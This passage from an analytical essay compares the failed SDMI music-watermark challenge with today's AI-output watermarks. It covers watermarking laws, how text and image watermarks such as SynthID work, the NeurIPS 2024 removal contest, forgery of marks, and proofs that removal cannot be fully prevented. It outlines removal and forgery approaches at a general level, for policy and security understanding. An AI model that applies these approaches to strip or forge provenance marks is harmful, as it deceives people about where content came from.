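Ohio's S 217 would have banned removing a watermark only when it was done "with the purpose of concealing" that AI made the content. This would have protected someone who destroyed a watermark by accident, but it might not have protected a researcher testing a removal attack, whose aim is to stop a detector from recognising AI content. A court might have decided that fooling a detector in a laboratory is not concealment, but the bill's wording does not settle the question.

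Fábrega and colleagues found that Ohio's bill was the only one of the seven with such a qualification. But the COPIED Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2024, also limited its general ban to people who knowingly remove provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive practice. That wording is safer for researchers than Ohio's, because a published experiment does not deceive anyone. The bill was stricter with online platforms, which could not remove the information even without a deceptive purpose, except in limited cases for their own security research. It would have treated violations as unfair or deceptive practices under the law that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

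California passed a narrower ban in 2025. AB 853 prohibits large online platforms from knowingly removing provenance data from content they distribute if the data meets recognised standards. The ban is due to take effect in January 2027 and does not cover researchers who remove watermarks in their own experiments.

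## What carries over to AI watermarks and what does not

People who work on AI watermarks mostly refer to SDMI indirectly, if at all. Even the members of Felten's team seem to rarely name it. Several critics, however, make arguments that its history would support.

The closest references come from blog comments. Schneier (2024) wrote in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* that Google's text watermark looked pretty good, and a reader asked whether it really differed from the digital watermarks that failed in the 1990s. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Is text watermarking a lost cause*, who had once analysed audio watermarks, thought text watermarking was a lost cause analytically but would stay viable "socially and legally for quite some time".

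EFF argues that people can remove a watermark from an AI image without visibly changing it. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) warns about false marks and notes that such problems have held back watermarks "even in closed systems", which fairly describes SDMI. An article in Lawfare argues that watermarks depend on a secret algorithm. SDMI's did, but the main text watermarks now in use have a published algorithm and a secret key.

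### How AI watermarks work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with its own probability, and it normally uses a random number to make the choice. A text watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Anyone with the key can check whether a long series of such choices matches it.

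The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out an early scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. Suppose the model would choose word i with probability pᵢ. The key gives each candidate word a random-looking number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Averaged over all keys, this picks each word exactly as often as the model would have anyway, so the writing gets no worse. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r. The detector recalculates r for every word in a text, without needing the prompt or the probabilities, and adds up

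−ln(1 − r)

Unmarked text scores 1 per word on average. In marked text, a word the model had a one-in-two chance of choosing scores 1.5 on average, and a word it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing scores about 2.9. A word the model was certain to choose still averages 1, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. Text watermarks are therefore weak in short passages, in most computer code and in human writing that a model has only proofread. Schneier reported that Google's method, SynthID-Text, works on as few as 200 tokens (words or parts of words). SynthID-Text is related to Aaronson's method, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

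Google's image watermark is more like SDMI's, because Google adds it to a finished image. One neural network makes small changes to the pixels and another detects them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

### What the law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Models launched before that date get a transition period, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The law professor Lilian Edwards considers that phrase crucial in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). A voluntary code of practice gives the details,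 and Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed it. Signatories prepare for plausible real-world attacks and keep their threat assessments up to date. Edwards concludes that a company can comply with a watermark that people can remove, if it has taken state-of-the-art precautions.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. Edwards calls it very similar and says that in 2027 it will also require a free detection tool. She describes it as covering text, but Aaronson says in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that California exempted text. Aaronson appears to be right, since the act refers to images, video and audio.

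SDMI's members could adopt none of the four imperfect watermarks, but these laws remove that choice. A company covered by Article 50 has to deploy some method, even if every available one has known weaknesses.

### What an attacker has to work with

Felten's team learned most by comparing a song with its marked version. Nobody can do this with Claude's text, because the model adds the watermark as it picks the words, so no unmarked version exists. SynthID images do have unmarked versions, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of marked and unmarked images make attacks much easier. Google can keep these pairs private when it marks its own images, but outside companies that use the watermark as a service have both versions.

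Google also trains its watermark to depend on the image, so that a pattern taken from one picture should not work on another. Technology A seems to have lacked this protection, since the team measured a filter on one song and applied the filter's inverse to another.

Detectors are a harder problem, because a detector that few people can use is of little help, but attackers can use a public one as an oracle to test whether they have removed a watermark. Google at first offered its image detector only to trusted testers, then in November 2025 let the public check images through its Gemini app. Aaronson complains that Google's restrictions on its text detector left his academic colleagues with no way to check their students' essays. Anthropic is planning a detection service for Claude's text, and the blogger Sean Goedecke expects the EU rules to make free detection available to every EU citizen.

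AI companies are still better placed here than SDMI would have been with a detector in every player. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can limit queries, as the EU code recommends, and can update the detector when it learns of an attack. It can't update the watermark on content that people have already downloaded. Verance had the same problem with discs it had already marked.

Of SDMI's mistakes, AI researchers have done the most to fix its reliance on secret designs. Technology A's key kept repeating, whereas the numbers used to generate a text watermark change with the preceding words. Christ, Gunn and Zamir later devised a version that nobody can detect without the key.

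This does little to prevent removal, though, because an attacker can destroy a watermark without finding it. Anthropic acknowledges that light editing will probably leave Claude's watermark detectable but a complete rewrite will remove it. An attacker needs only the text to rewrite it. By late August 2026, a developer had released a tool that he says removes the watermark, according to Edwards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create the same problem for AI watermarking that old, unmarked CDs created for SDMI. An AI detector can't treat unmarked content as suspicious, since it may come from a person or from a model whose operator adds no watermark, and a stronger watermark would not change this.

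### The 2024 removal contest

The nearest modern equivalent to SDMI's challenge is "Erasing the Invisible", a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Entrants received 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks, without the originals, and tried to remove the marks while preserving the images' quality. In the "black-box" track they knew nothing about the watermarks. In the "beige-box" track the organisers told them which method had produced each mark, but not its settings. The contest ran for just over seven weeks, more than twice as long as SDMI's, and each team could check its score up to five times a day in each track.

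The organisers set their detector to wrongly flag one unmarked image in 1,000. Software scored the quality of the altered images, and human judges checked the final rankings so that nobody could win by gaming the formula. The contest drw 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding et al., 2025) found that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping quality high. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning team left the watermark detectable in 4.3% of its black-box images and 3.7% of its beige-box images.

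Watermarks survived in about 13 of 300 images in one track and 11 of 300 in the other. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* (2025) describes eight watermarking set-ups, from older, basic ones to the state of the art. With so few survivors, no watermark used on a large share of the images in either track can have held up well. The entrants also removed the watermarks without access to originals, which had helped Felten's team most. Keeping the method secret seems to have made little difference, although the comparison is rough because the two tracks used different mixes of watermarks.

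Erasing the Invisible (2024) handled publication very differently from SDMI. Its organisers told teams not to share code during the contest, and leading teams had to show the organisers their methods before they could win a prize. The organisers invited the winners to give a talk and later released the images, the evaluation software and the results.

There is less evidence about the watermarks companies have deployed. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that researchers removed marks more than half the time from several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, without knowing how the systems worked. A developer has also published code that supposedly defeats SynthID, but Google denies that it works as claimed, and AI Productivity found no rigorous independent test.

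*SoK* (2025) surveyed 22 audio watermarks and rebuilt nine to test on speech and music. None withstood every kind of distortion tested. The researchers called their work the first large-scale measurement of audio watermarks, even though it came almost 25 years after SDMI's challenge.

AI watermarks still have no standard test. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that this lets a company use a weak watermark and still claim to comply with the law. SDMI's challenge had serious flaws, but it at least tested all four watermarks with the same task.

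### Whether any watermark could resist removal

Felten's team withdrew its early claim that no public watermark could stop copying. Zhang, Barak and colleagues have since proved something similar about AI watermarks. Their proof assumes that an attacker can tell whether an altered output is still good, and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality. It also assumes that enough of these changes can turn the output into practically any other good answer to the same request.

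If all this holds, the attacker ends up with effectively a random good answer. A usable detector rarely flags unmarked content, so it must leave most good answers unflagged, and the attacker's version will probably be one of them. The proof doesn't depend on how the watermark works or on whether its key is secret.

The last assumption is the weakest. Two commenters on Aaronson's post doubted that small edits could reach every good answer without passing through bad ones. For example, two good essays on the same question might have different structures, with no acceptable version in between. One commenter added that the proof allows the number of changes to grow with the number of good answers, which could make the attack far too slow to carry out. Aaronson calls the assumptions plausible and takes the result to mean that no text watermark will be foolproof. That is reasonable, but the proof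 doesn't show that removal will always be practical. Gowal and colleagues also accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks on SynthID too expensive to carry out at scale.

### Forged marks

SDMI's contest did not cover forgery, including the repair of fragile watermarks. Forgery matters more for AI content because a forged watermark can make a real photograph look fake. A politician could use one to dismiss a genuine recording, or someone could use one to get a writer accused of using AI.

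In practice, an AI watermark needs to be hard to forge as well as hard to remove. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, suggest that the first requirement applies to traditional watermarks and the second to AI watermarks. But the security company HiddenLayer found that it could add the watermark of Amazon's Titan image generator to any picture, and could also remove it from pictures Titan had made. Amazon had fixed the flaw by 13 September 2024. Google's researchers suggest a second check, which would require an image with the right mark to also match a stored record of something the model had produced.

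Even a genuine watermark can mislead people. Claude's watermark shows only that Claude probably had some part in a text, and Edwards reports that fiction writers fear for their reputations if readers think AI wrote the whole text. Fernandez, Level and Furon argue in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking* that deciding how far to trust a detector's result is a bigger problem than making watermarks robust. For false accusations they are probably right, because a more robust watermark would not show how much of the text Claude wrote.

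### Players and platforms

SDMI's watermark would have been useless unless manufacturers built players that enforced its restrictions. Verance, which owned Technology A, later solved this problem with Cinavia, an audio watermark for films. From 2012, the licence for Blu-ray's copy protection required new players to detect it. A player that detects the mark in an unauthorised copy mutes the sound or stops the film, but software without a detector plays the same copy normally. Cinavia stayed in use because film studios and their partners could make detection a condition of selling a player.

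Nobody has that kind of control over the devices on which people view AI content. Social media platforms come closest, since they could check every upload. Edwards cites a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing, which found that no major platform had begun to filter content by watermark, although some label it. A person who leaves the mark in place therefore loses much less than the owner of an SDMI player would have, because the image still opens and the text is still readable.

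*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) draws on Blu-ray's system to propose that cameras and recorders sign real content, instead of marking AI content. EFF also prefers this approach, because publishers want to keep a signature that helps prove a photograph is real. It would avoid the contest over removing marks, but a missing signature would mean little until most cameras added one and most websites preserved it.

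### One song and a thousand images

SDMI's watermark also had a different purpose from an AI watermark. SDMI was trying to stop copying, and one person could defeat that by removing the watermark from a song and sharing the copy with everyone. An AI watermark identifies many separate pieces of content, and removing it from one leaves the others marked.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 watermarked images and people remove the mark from 50. A detector can still find the other 950, so the watermark remains mostly effective. But if people made ten of the images to deceive someone, and all ten are among the 50, the detector misses every dangerous image. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, similarly considers it realistic to identify most AI content but expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

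Removal software makes the two cases more alike, because one program can serve everyone, just as one copy of a song with its watermark removed could. People still have to find and use the program, and Edwards expects that most won't. She thinks ordinary users will accept marks that companies add automatically, while unscrupulous people and technically skilled ones will avoid them. But the complaints about Claude's watermark suggest that some ordinary users do want it gone, and students who submit AI essays have an even stronger motive to remove watermarks. According to Aaronson, OpenAI decided against watermarking its text partly because it feared customers would leave for a rival that didn't.

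Susser and colleagues propose a use for watermarks that tolerates some removal. They compare it to wastewater testing, which health officials use to measure how far a disease has spread through a town without identifying who has it. A music-streaming service could estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-generated, or a site for scientific preprints could track how much AI text its papers contain. With the invented numbers above, researchers who knew that people strip 5% of marks could divide 950 by 0.95 to get the true total of 1,000. In practice they would have to estimate that rate, and their count would still miss everything from models that add no watermark.
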